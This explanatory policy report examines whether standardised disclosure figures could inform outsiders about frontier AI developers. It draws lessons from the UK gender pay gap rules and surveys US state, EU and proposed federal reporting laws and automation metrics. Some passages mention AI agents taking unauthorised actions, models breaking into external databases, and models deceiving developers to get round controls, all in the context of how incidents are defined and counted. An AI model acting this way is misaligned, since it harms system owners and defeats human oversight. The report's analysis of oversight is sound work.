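# Standard disclosure figures for frontier AI developers: what they could show and what totals and averages conceal

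## What is a standard disclosure figure, and what decides whether it informs?

A standard disclosure figure is a statistic that every company under a reporting rule must calculate by the same published method and release at set intervals. Governments and policy groups want such figures from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by how much computation they use in training and by their revenue or spending. Candidate figures include the share of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, the share of resources a company spends on safety, and the number of serious incidents in a period. Each company would calculate its own figures, and a senior executive would sign them.

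Demand for standard disclosure figures comes from outsiders' lack of information about frontier AI. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that without information from developers, policymakers can neither assess the risks of these systems for themselves nor decide where to intervene. Outsiders know least about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. A number that every developer reports by the same rule could be a simple way to provide some of that information, but whether it informs depends on details that seem clerical, such as the measurement date or the choice of denominator. Large British employers have had to publish a figure of this kind for every year since 2017, and the rules behind it are short enough to show how each detail affects what readers can learn.

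### The UK gender pay gap rules

*The Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations 2017* apply to private and voluntary employers with 250 or more employees. Each year such an employer must publish six things: the mean and the median gap in hourly pay, the mean and the median gap in bonuses, the proportions of men and of women who received a bonus, and the proportions of men and women in each quarter of the workforce when ranked by hourly pay. The hourly gap is

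$$\text{gap} = \frac{A - B}{A} \times 100$$

where A is the average hourly pay of the men and B that of the women. A positive result means that women earn less. The same formula serves for the mean and for the median.

Employers measure hourly pay over the week or month of pay that contains a fixed snapshot date, 5 April. The Government Equalities Office's *Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Reporting* (2016), a consultation on the draft rules, explained that an April date largely avoids seasonal swings in the workforce, and that using a single pay period spares employers from tracking everyone who left or was promoted during the year. However, a pay rise in May does not enter the hourly figure until the following spring.

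The Government Equalities Office wanted employers to report both the median and the mean gender pay gap. It wanted the median because a few very high earners cannot move it, and the mean because it includes the extremes, where women are often concentrated among the lowest paid and men among the highest. The government's statutory guidance, *Making your calculations*, uses the example of an invented employer, Acme Ltd, with 1,345 men and 3,100 women on full pay. The men earn a mean of £17.51 an hour and the women £15.13, a gap of 13.59%. Median hourly pay is £15 for men and £14 for women, a gap of 6.67%. Both figures are correct, but the mean gap is about twice the median gap. The mean gap is not always larger. In Digital Catapult's *2025 to 2026 Gender pay gap report*, a real filing from a London technology organisation, the median gap is 21.0% and the mean gap is 15.9%.

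The pay quarters show how women and men are distributed across the pay range, which neither average can. Women are 70% of Acme's full-pay workforce, but 83.2% of its lowest-paid quarter and 32.5% of its highest-paid quarter. More than half of Acme's men are in the highest-paid quarter. Employers can use these percentages to see where women's careers stall, which is the reason the government gave for asking for them.

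Finally, a director (or the equivalent in a partnership or association) must sign a statement that the information is accurate. The signatory's name and job title appear on a government website. Digital Catapult, for example, lists its chief financial officer. The Regulations do not require an outside audit. According to the government's *Overview* of the rules, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can take enforcement action over late or inaccurate figures, and a late employer gets a publicly visible "late badge".

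### The parts of a figure

Anyone who writes a rule like this has to settle eight questions, and most problems with disclosure figures come from one of them.

Hourly pay under the UK rules includes basic pay, allowances, shift premiums and a share of bonuses, but not overtime, redundancy payments or benefits in kind such as company cars. The Government Equalities Office took its draft definition from a national earnings survey so that readers could compare an employer's gap with the national one.

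The *denominator* is the quantity that divides a count or a sum to give a rate or an average. Acme's average bonus is £1,650 for men and £1,490 for women, a gap of 9.7%, but under the rule these averages cover only people who received a bonus, who were 94.5% of the men and 64.0% of the women. If the same money is averaged over all the men and all the women, the gap is about 39%. The choice of denominator also changes a compulsory figure that a frontier developer already files. Large British companies must report how quickly they pay suppliers, and DeepMind Technologies (2026), the company behind Google's AI laboratory in London, reported that in the first half of 2026 it paid 40% of its invoices by value, and 16% by number, within 30 days.

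*The population covered* is the set of people or cases that the rule includes. The pay gap rules exclude partners in a firm and, for hourly pay, anyone on reduced pay because of leave. The guidance on *Preparing your data* gives the example of a woman on statutory maternity pay. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that contractors who work through their own service companies are also excluded. Another law firm, Macfarlanes, describes a larger omission, which arises when a corporate group employs its senior executives through a separate company with fewer than 250 staff. Their pay may then never be reported, which could skew the group's gap. All of these exclusions are lawful. Coverage also depends on which cases a company's records can identify. DeepMind Technologies states that its billing system cannot distinguish contracts covered by the payment rules from other contracts, so its statistics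 may include some of both.

A disclosure figure covers either a single date or a reporting period. A single date suits a level, such as a rate of pay or a headcount, while events need a period over which the company adds them up. The UK pay rules use both, with hourly pay measured at 5 April and bonuses over the twelve months ending that day.

*The averaging rule* turns many cases into one number, and Acme's two hourly gaps show how much that number can depend on the rule. A *breakdown* gives the same figure, or a closely related one, for each subgroup, as the pay quarters do.

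The two remaining parts are the *recipient* and the *signatory*. Pay gap figures are published for everyone, but a figure can also go to a limited group. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give details of training and development only to governments, and share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. The signatory is the person who vouches for the figure. If that person works for the company and no outsider checks the records, the figure is self-attested.

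### Figures and narratives

Most of what frontier developers have published about safety is narrative. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for and how it will respond to them. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards contain many numbers, but the developer chooses which tests to run and how to score them. A figure becomes standard only when someone other than the developer has set the method and every company has to use it.

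The UK regime requires the figures but makes a supporting narrative optional. Google UK's *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26* gives a mean hourly gap of 9%, a median gap of 11% and a mean bonus gap of 43%, along with several pages on mentoring schemes and recruitment partnerships. The company attributes the gaps to the shortage of women in senior and technical roles. A reader can rank the 9% against any other large employer in the country, but can't do the same with the explanation, which the company wrote to be read sympathetically. Without some explanation, though, the reader can't tell what caused the 9% gap. Standard figures should therefore supplement the narrative rather than replace it.

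### An invented AI figure, part by part

Suppose a developer counts 300 serious unauthorised actions in 100 million agent sessions over the first half of a year, and reports "3 serious unauthorised actions per million agent sessions". An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An unauthorised action is something it did without permission, such as deleting files or using a password it came across. Readers can learn almost nothing from the reported figure alone, although it sounds precise.

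A count of "serious" actions needs a threshold, in money lost or systems affected, and a rule for whether to include attempts that a safeguard blocked. (Kolt and colleagues include near misses among the things developers should report.) It also needs a rule for what counts as one action, because an agent that sends 500 emails without permission could be counted as taking one action or 500. A bigger problem is that the company can count only what it notices, so the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases it detects. A developer with 10 actions per million that detects 30% of them reports 3, while a developer with 4 per million that detects 90% reports 3.6 and looks worse. Without an estimate of the detection rate, a reader cannot tell whether a company reports a low rate because it is safe or because it misses cases.

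The denominator has a similar problem, because sessions have no standard length. If one developer's sessions average six minutes and another's average two hours, a rate of 3 per million sessions means one action per about 33,000 hours of agent work at the first company and one per about 670,000 hours at the second, a twentyfold difference. A company could also lower its rate just by splitting long sessions into short ones.

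The figure also depends on whose sessions it counts. The developer's own staff may run agents with far wider permissions than any customer has, and test runs might be included or left out. Some customers run the model on systems whose logs the developer never sees. If the denominator includes their sessions but their incidents go uncounted, the reported rate falls even though incidents are no less common. The reporting period creates a similar but smaller problem. An action from May that the company discovers in August belongs in a report it has already filed, so it goes uncounted unless the rule requires corrections.

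Now suppose that 2 million of the 100 million sessions were internal and that 200 of the 300 actions happened there. The rate is then 100 per million for internal sessions and about 1 per million for outside customers. The pooled rate is 3 per million, and the average of the two rates, weighted equally, is about 50. The arithmetic is correct for all four figures, and an executive could honestly sign any of them. But an executive who confirms only that 300 divided by 100 million is 3 per million promises much less than one who confirms that the company's monitoring would have caught most of what happened. The recipient of the report also matters, because a regulator with the power to ask for logs can follow up a strange figure, while a newspaper reader mostly cannot.

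### Three tests

*Does the figure track the risk it stands for?* This is the tracking test, and the gender pay gap only partly passes it. The government's *Overview* warns that the gender pay gap is different from equal pay, the legal duty to pay men and women the same for work of equal value. An employer can meet that duty and still report a wide gap because men hold most of its senior jobs. Another could underpay women in every role and report a small gap because many of its senior staff are women. The figure tracks how men and women are spread across jobs at least as much as it tracks unfair treatment, so a reader who takes it as a measure of discrimination can be misled even when the number is accurate. The invented AI rate has a worse defect, because better monitoring raises it. It also gives a catastrophic action the same weight as one that only just crosses the threshold.

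A disclosure figure is more informative if readers can compare it between companies and over time. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose a public catalogue of standardised measures for AI systems, each defined tightly enough to make results comparable, down to the data that an assessor must use. They would let companies assess themselves in some cases and would bring in outside checks where a comparison looks suspicious. The UK hourly gap is fairly easy to compare because the Regulations spell out the calculation step by step. Even when definitions match, small numbers can make a comparison unreliable. A smaller developer that records 3 actions in 1 million sessions has the same rate as a larger one that records 300 in 100 million. But if the actions occur independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate per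 million runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 for the smaller developer and from about 2.7 to 3.4 for the larger one. A rise from 3 to 5 per million might therefore be chance at the smaller developer, but would indicate a real change at the larger one.

*Could the figure change anyone's decision?* Kolt and colleagues organise their proposal around "decision-relevant information", which helps its recipients choose a technical, organisational or policy response. One way to apply this test is to ask, before anybody collects the data, what a given person would do differently if the rate were 30 instead of 3. A regulator might open an inquiry, a corporate customer might restrict what its agents can access, and a board might delay a release. If nobody can name such a response, the figure will cost money to produce and change nothing. The British government wrote a version of this question into its own rules,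 which require ministers to review at least every five years whether the Regulations achieve their objectives. Subject to legislation, large employers will also have to publish an action plan alongside their figures from spring 2027, which suggests that ministers do not expect publishing the figures to be enough.

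## Which figures must frontier AI developers report today?

Three American state laws and the European Union's AI Act now require frontier developers to report information, most of it in prose. The state laws require no safety statistics. The European rules require several figures about how a company built its model, but the public does not receive them. The only safety-related count that will be published company by company comes from a California law on companion chatbots, which may not apply to the largest developers.

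### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

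A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures its models against theft and manages the risk from internal use. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Seven of the report's items are administrative, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. The other four summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and anything else the company did to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers publish only the seven administrative items.

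The remaining reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if lives are in danger. The incident form has four entries: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

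These lists contain 25 items, plus the internal-use summary, and only the two dates could count as quantities. A developer may well include figures in its summaries, and a system card counts as a transparency report under the law if it has the required contents. But the law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how to score them. A developer could comply by stating that its model stayed below the developer's own threshold for biological risk, with or without giving a score.

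In its findings, the legislature says that not all developers report consistently and therefore calls for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The duties that follow standardize only the headings. The law's numbers are in its definitions. A catastrophic risk, for example, is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer must know its training compute and revenue to work out whether the law applies, but need not report either.

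There is a serious argument for leaving the content of disclosures open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones leave people exposed. By its account, SB 53 lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. A statistic that legislators fixed in 2025 might have been the wrong one within a year. However, the report also says that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. Until it does, each company largely decides for itself how much evidence its summaries contain.

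In principle, someone could turn the incident reports into a figure by counting them, but the definition makes the count a poor guide to how often models misbehave. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
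- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such a break-in would fall outside the first three categories if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed well below a billion dollars. It would fall into the fourth only if the model had also deceived its developer and someone judged that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A developer whose models broke into many databases in a year could therefore correctly report no critical safety incidents. Outsiders will not see the individual reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information.

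### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature has largely copied California's model. An amendment to its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act has the same ten subjects for the framework, eleven items for the transparency report and four entries for an incident as California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature's published code.

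New York's rules differ from California's in small ways that affect the reports. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while a Californian one need only describe how the company approaches it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years. If they or their ultimate parent are privately held, the statement must list the names of everyone who owns 5% or more.

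Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. The law again requires a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements. It also requires a yearly independent compliance audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in American law. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one Pritzker signed, delays the framework and the audit until 2028. That version also requires developers to supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A common format makes it easier for software to collect every company's summaries,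 but two summaries could still contain the results of entirely different tests.

New York and Illinois might be able to require standard figures without a new statute, because in both states the responsible agency prescribes the form of the disclosure statement and decides what information it must include. An agency might try to add training compute or the number of agent sessions inside the company, for example. It is unclear whether a court would accept such an addition to what is mainly a register of companies and their owners.

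### The European documentation form

The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024), part of the AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, the number of data points, the computing resources and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act, provides a form for this information that specifies the units and precision required.

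Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a company records the following, each to at least two significant figures unless noted:

- the total number of parameters
- the number of data points for training, testing and validation, with the unit defined
- training time, in days elapsed and in days of hardware use, to at least one significant figure
- training compute, in operations
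- energy used for training, in megawatt-hours
- the computation the model uses to run a benchmark task

The precision of the figures depends on who receives them. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can see training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. If companies round down, models trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations look identical to a national authority, although the second used about eight times as much compute. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, learn only which of eight size ranges it falls into, the highest being anything above a trillion parameters. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the "number of parameters" among the information downstream providers should receive, so the form gives them less detail than the wording of the Act suggests.

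The form has no filing date. Companies must give downstream providers their part without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. A regulator who wanted to compare every developer's energy use would have to justify the request to each of them. The public doesn't receive the form. It gets a separate summary of the training data, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* allows companies to write in narrative form.

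None of these figures records a harm or a failed safeguard. Training compute comes closest to a measure of risk, because it has a legal consequence. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings it under the Code's chapter on safety and security, though the threshold is under review. Compute therefore passes the decision test from the first section. It does less well on the tracking test, because it measures how much calculation went into a model and is a weak indicator of what the model does afterwards.

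The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a separate chapter on safety and security, also relies on written reports about safety rather than standard figures. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks and their mitigation before they put it on the market. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Key performance indicators had been a possibility, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none, and its drafters warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

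### A yearly count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243 comes much closer to requiring a standard figure like the one in the gender pay gap rules. It covers operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional company. A bill analysis for the California Legislature lists Replika and Character.ai as platforms explicitly marketed for this purpose and contrasts them with general-use models such as ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of a frontier developer's own business the law would cover.

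The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires each chatbot operator, from 1 July 2027, to report how many notifications it issued in the preceding calendar year referring users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The first reports should therefore cover 2026. Operators report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data on its website. They must also report their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for stopping the chatbot from producing responses about it (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

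Every operator reports the same event, over the same period, to the same recipient, which none of the frontier laws achieves. It is much less clear what the count would show about danger to users. A high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the operator detects distress well, that its system sends a hotline number whenever someone writes the word "die", or simply that the service is popular. Suppose one operator has 10 million users and issues 20,000 referrals, and another has 1 million users and issues 8,000. The second would report fewer referrals despite issuing four times as many per user.

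Readers will not be able to make that correction from the reports alone. The statute provides that a report "shall include only the information listed", and the number of users, which is the denominator they would need, is not on the list. The restriction is probably meant to protect privacy, since the same sentence bars personal information about users. The reports also count notifications rather than people, so one person who receives the hotline number ten times adds ten to the total.

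According to an earlier analysis for the California Legislature, a previous version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. The second count was the most informative figure in any version because it measured something the product did. It would still have depended on the operator's ability to find such conversations, and that version paired both counts with regular independent audits. The current law instead requires operators to report how often they responded, which is easier to count but reveals less about whether the chatbot itself caused any harm.

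The table shows what developers must report under each of the five regimes. Any details in the Illinois entries that are not in the law firms' accounts of the signed Act come from the engrossed text.

| Law | Figure required | Recipient | Frequency | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Public for the framework and transparency report; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Framework reviewed yearly; transparency report at each release; internal-use summary every three months; incidents within 15 days | Signed 29 September 2025 |
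| New York RAISE Act | None | Public, and an office within the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement every two years | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Public, the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
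| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Parameters, data points, training time, training compute, energy, inference compute | AI Office and national authorities on request; some items to downstream providers | One form per model, with no fixed filing date | Final Code July 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referral notifications | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | Yearly | 1 July 2027 |

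### Proposals for a federal law

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July 2026 bill now before Congress, would replace much of the state legislation. A week after the November midterm elections, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that SB 53 raises. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

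Its reporting duties would resemble those in the state laws, and nothing it lists for developers to disclose is a statistic. Large developers would publish a framework, and every frontier developer would publish a machine-readable transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also send the Department of Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

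The bill defines one financial figure fairly carefully: spending on AI development. A developer would count as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and it would have to redo the calculation on the first day of every month. Spending covers training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company's accounts treat the money as an expense or as an investment. The definition therefore has most of what a standard figure needs, including a scope, a period, a measurement date and a rule that removes one obvious accounting difference. But the total is used only to decide which developers are covered, and no clause on public reporting requires the company to disclose it.

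Two other provisions could lead to standard figures later. Officials could issue regulations on the approaches and formats of reports, and could require additional information about incidents. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and metrics when it applied for a licence. Regulators would have to set minimum requirements for the assessments, but verifiers might still measure developers in quite different ways unless those requirements included common metrics.

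The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. Laws that protect minors and rules on how companies deploy AI would survive. SB 243's requirement to report a referral count might therefore outlast the three frontier laws.

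Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed its own template for legislators, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which would require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranks it among the lightest proposals it examined. The paper finds that Anthropic's proposal, like every other it compared, would require developers to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. A company can meet all four requirements without reporting a standard figure.

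### How far the reports can be compared

CSIS compared nine schemes, six of them state bills, and interpreted their shared duties as an emerging consensus on how to govern a frontier model. The schemes agree about which documents a company should produce. The contents of those documents would be hard to compare, first because the schemes differ on who has to write them.

A young laboratory might train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, spend $2 billion on AI over three years and earn $100 million in that time. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under the three state laws, so its transparency report under those laws could consist of the seven administrative items, with nothing about catastrophic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside all the American schemes but above the European threshold for systemic risk. An average across "frontier developers"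 would therefore cover a different group of companies in each jurisdiction.

Incident counts have the same problem. If thieves copied a developer's model weights and no one was hurt, the theft by itself would not be a critical safety incident under the state definitions, because their category for stolen weights requires death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition, so it would include the theft, and in Europe the theft would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer could therefore correctly report zero incidents in California and one in the EU for the same event.

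Reporting deadlines also differ. A developer that discovers an incident on 28 December has until 31 December to report it in New York but until 12 January in California, so the two states may well record it in different years. If the developer later learns that the event was worse than it first thought, it "may" file an amended report under all three state texts, but none requires it to.

Even within a single state, risk assessments may measure different things, because each developer defines its own capability thresholds, chooses the relevant tests and summarises the results. One company's threshold for biological risk might be that the model helps novices complete half the steps of a laboratory protocol, while another's might be a score of 80% on a written expert examination. Both companies could report that their models are below the threshold, and readers could not tell which model is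 more dangerous. Both could also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

The European form does better for some entries. Parameters are fairly simple to count, and the form prevents some confusion by defining the unit and the required precision. But the Act leaves the method for calculating compute and energy to later legislation, and until that exists each company describes the method it used. One company might meter its electricity while another estimates it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and the form does not specify whether the total includes cooling. The company also chooses the task for which it reports the computation a model uses when it runs. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and a company that chose to generate 10,000 would report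 a figure roughly ten times smaller for the same model. The AI Office could correct for that because the company must describe the task, but it could not correct for a difference in method that the company's description leaves out. For energy, the form recommends a description of 100 words.

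## Which figures have been proposed, and what would each one measure?

Most of the figures that researchers and policy groups have proposed concern AI research automation, the use of AI systems to carry out AI research and development. Automation matters to outsiders because it could speed up AI progress, so that dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. It could also weaken human oversight, because people would check a smaller share of the work. Some companies already volunteer figures on automation, but these measure neither the speed of research nor the quality of oversight. The proposed figures are meant to measure both, using data on computing, spending, staff time, human review and misbehaviour by AI systems.

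### Figures that companies already volunteer

The best-known voluntary figures are shares of code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call for the claim that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80%. That figure comes from internal data and covers code merged into production systems as of May 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

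Both companies did their own counting, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable. New code may include an experiment that a programmer abandons the same afternoon, while merged code includes only what the company has accepted into a shared codebase. Neither term makes clear who wrote a function that Claude drafted and an engineer half rewrote. Chan and colleagues note that much of this work will be partly human and partly AI-generated, and that companies may need new systems to track who or what produced each part.

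The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. BeInCrypto reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024. If that figure and the 80% cover the same code, people still wrote up to a fifth of it, which could be as much as 1.6 times their total daily output in 2024. Claude may therefore have added a great deal of code without replacing much of what engineers used to write.

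Nor does eight times as much code mean eight times as much research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Under that law, speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If coding takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

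$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding takes up 40% of the time spent on a project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. Anthropic gave a similar estimate in its August risk report, describing its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

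*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from Anthropic, a mean productivity gain of four times among staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. A person's productivity and a company's research speed are different quantities, so both numbers could be right. Staff surveys are weak evidence for either. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys, which METR knew from its own earlier research. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before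 automating all of it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index is more informative than a share of code because it concerns who directs the work, and the gap between 80% for code and 26% here suggests how different writing code and leading research are. But a model that rates its own work or that of a closely related model might have a consistent bias, and changing the rating model partway through could move the share even if the work stayed the same. The index also doesn't measure speed-up, since a task that Claude leads could take as long as one that a person leads. And "under human supervision" could mean that someone checks each result or that someone approves a summary at the end of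 the day.

Researchers disagree about whether automation has already sped up AI progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, sets out the conflicting evidence. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have started a new, higher trendline, but independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

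### Where the computing power, money and time go

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which rely on records that companies already keep. For one metric, the distribution of compute, a company would report how much computing power it uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for its own staff's use of AI and for customers' use. If AI agents take over more of the research, internal use should grow. Comparing it with customers' use helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. If both double, the company has probably just grown. If internal use triples while customers' use stays flat, the company has probably automated more.

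Companies track computing closely to control costs, so the main difficulty is sorting it into categories. Software could tag each job automatically, but some jobs fit two categories, for example when an AI agent trains a small model to test an idea. The internal share may also fall even though AI does as much research as before or more, because a more efficient model needs less computing for the same work. A surge of customers would lower the share too. Competitors could learn a lot from these numbers, and Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, the first main stage of training.

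The capital share is easier to calculate:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

The capital share is the proportion of total spending that goes on computing, where the total also includes labour and all other costs. It should rise as AI takes over work from people. Companies already record these costs for budgets and tax, and standard tax definitions of research could make the results easier to compare. However, the share also changes for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on staff and other costs, giving a capital share of 60%. If it then spends another $1 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 80%, although the same people are doing the same work. If computing prices halve instead, the share falls to about 43%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading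 the capital share alongside the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra money went on training or on running AI agents.

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that classifies what is on their screens. Categories would include writing code, designing experiments, prompting AI tools and reviewing their output, and the company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from ordinary research tasks to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation.

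The software can't record mental effort or an idea that comes to someone on the way home, and employees may reasonably object to the software. The share of time spent on each activity also changes when a company changes its priorities. Using review time to measure oversight is a more serious problem. Suppose the same researchers spend 20% of their time on review in both January and December, while the amount of AI output grows eightfold. The reported figure is still 20%, but each piece of output gets an eighth of the attention on average.

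### Who decides, and who checks

Three other metrics concern oversight more directly. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. More automation could widen this gap, for instance if AI produces work faster than people can check it. It could also narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept.

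The metric on high-stakes decisions would cover choices such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. For each decision, staff would answer a short survey about what AI contributed, with options ranging from drafting a memo to making a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add the survey to the sign-off it already requires for such decisions.

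The answers would be subjective. A manager who asked a model for three options and picked the first may sincerely describe the decision as her own, and staff may have reputational reasons to play down AI's part. The survey also doesn't record whether the decisions were good, so heavy use of AI could mean either that a company trusts it too much or that its advice is excellent.

*Oversight retrospectives* come closest to measuring how well people check AI's work. A company would check random samples of AI-generated output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, for defects. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, how severe any defect was and when somebody found it. It would report the proportion of items with defects and the time until discovery for each level of oversight. If defects become more common at the same level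 of oversight, the work probably needs more checking.

Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. People can mostly agree on what a bug is, but they may disagree about whether a research analysis is flawed, and they may not discover a flaw until years later. "Human review" might mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. A company's existing checks may also catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes.

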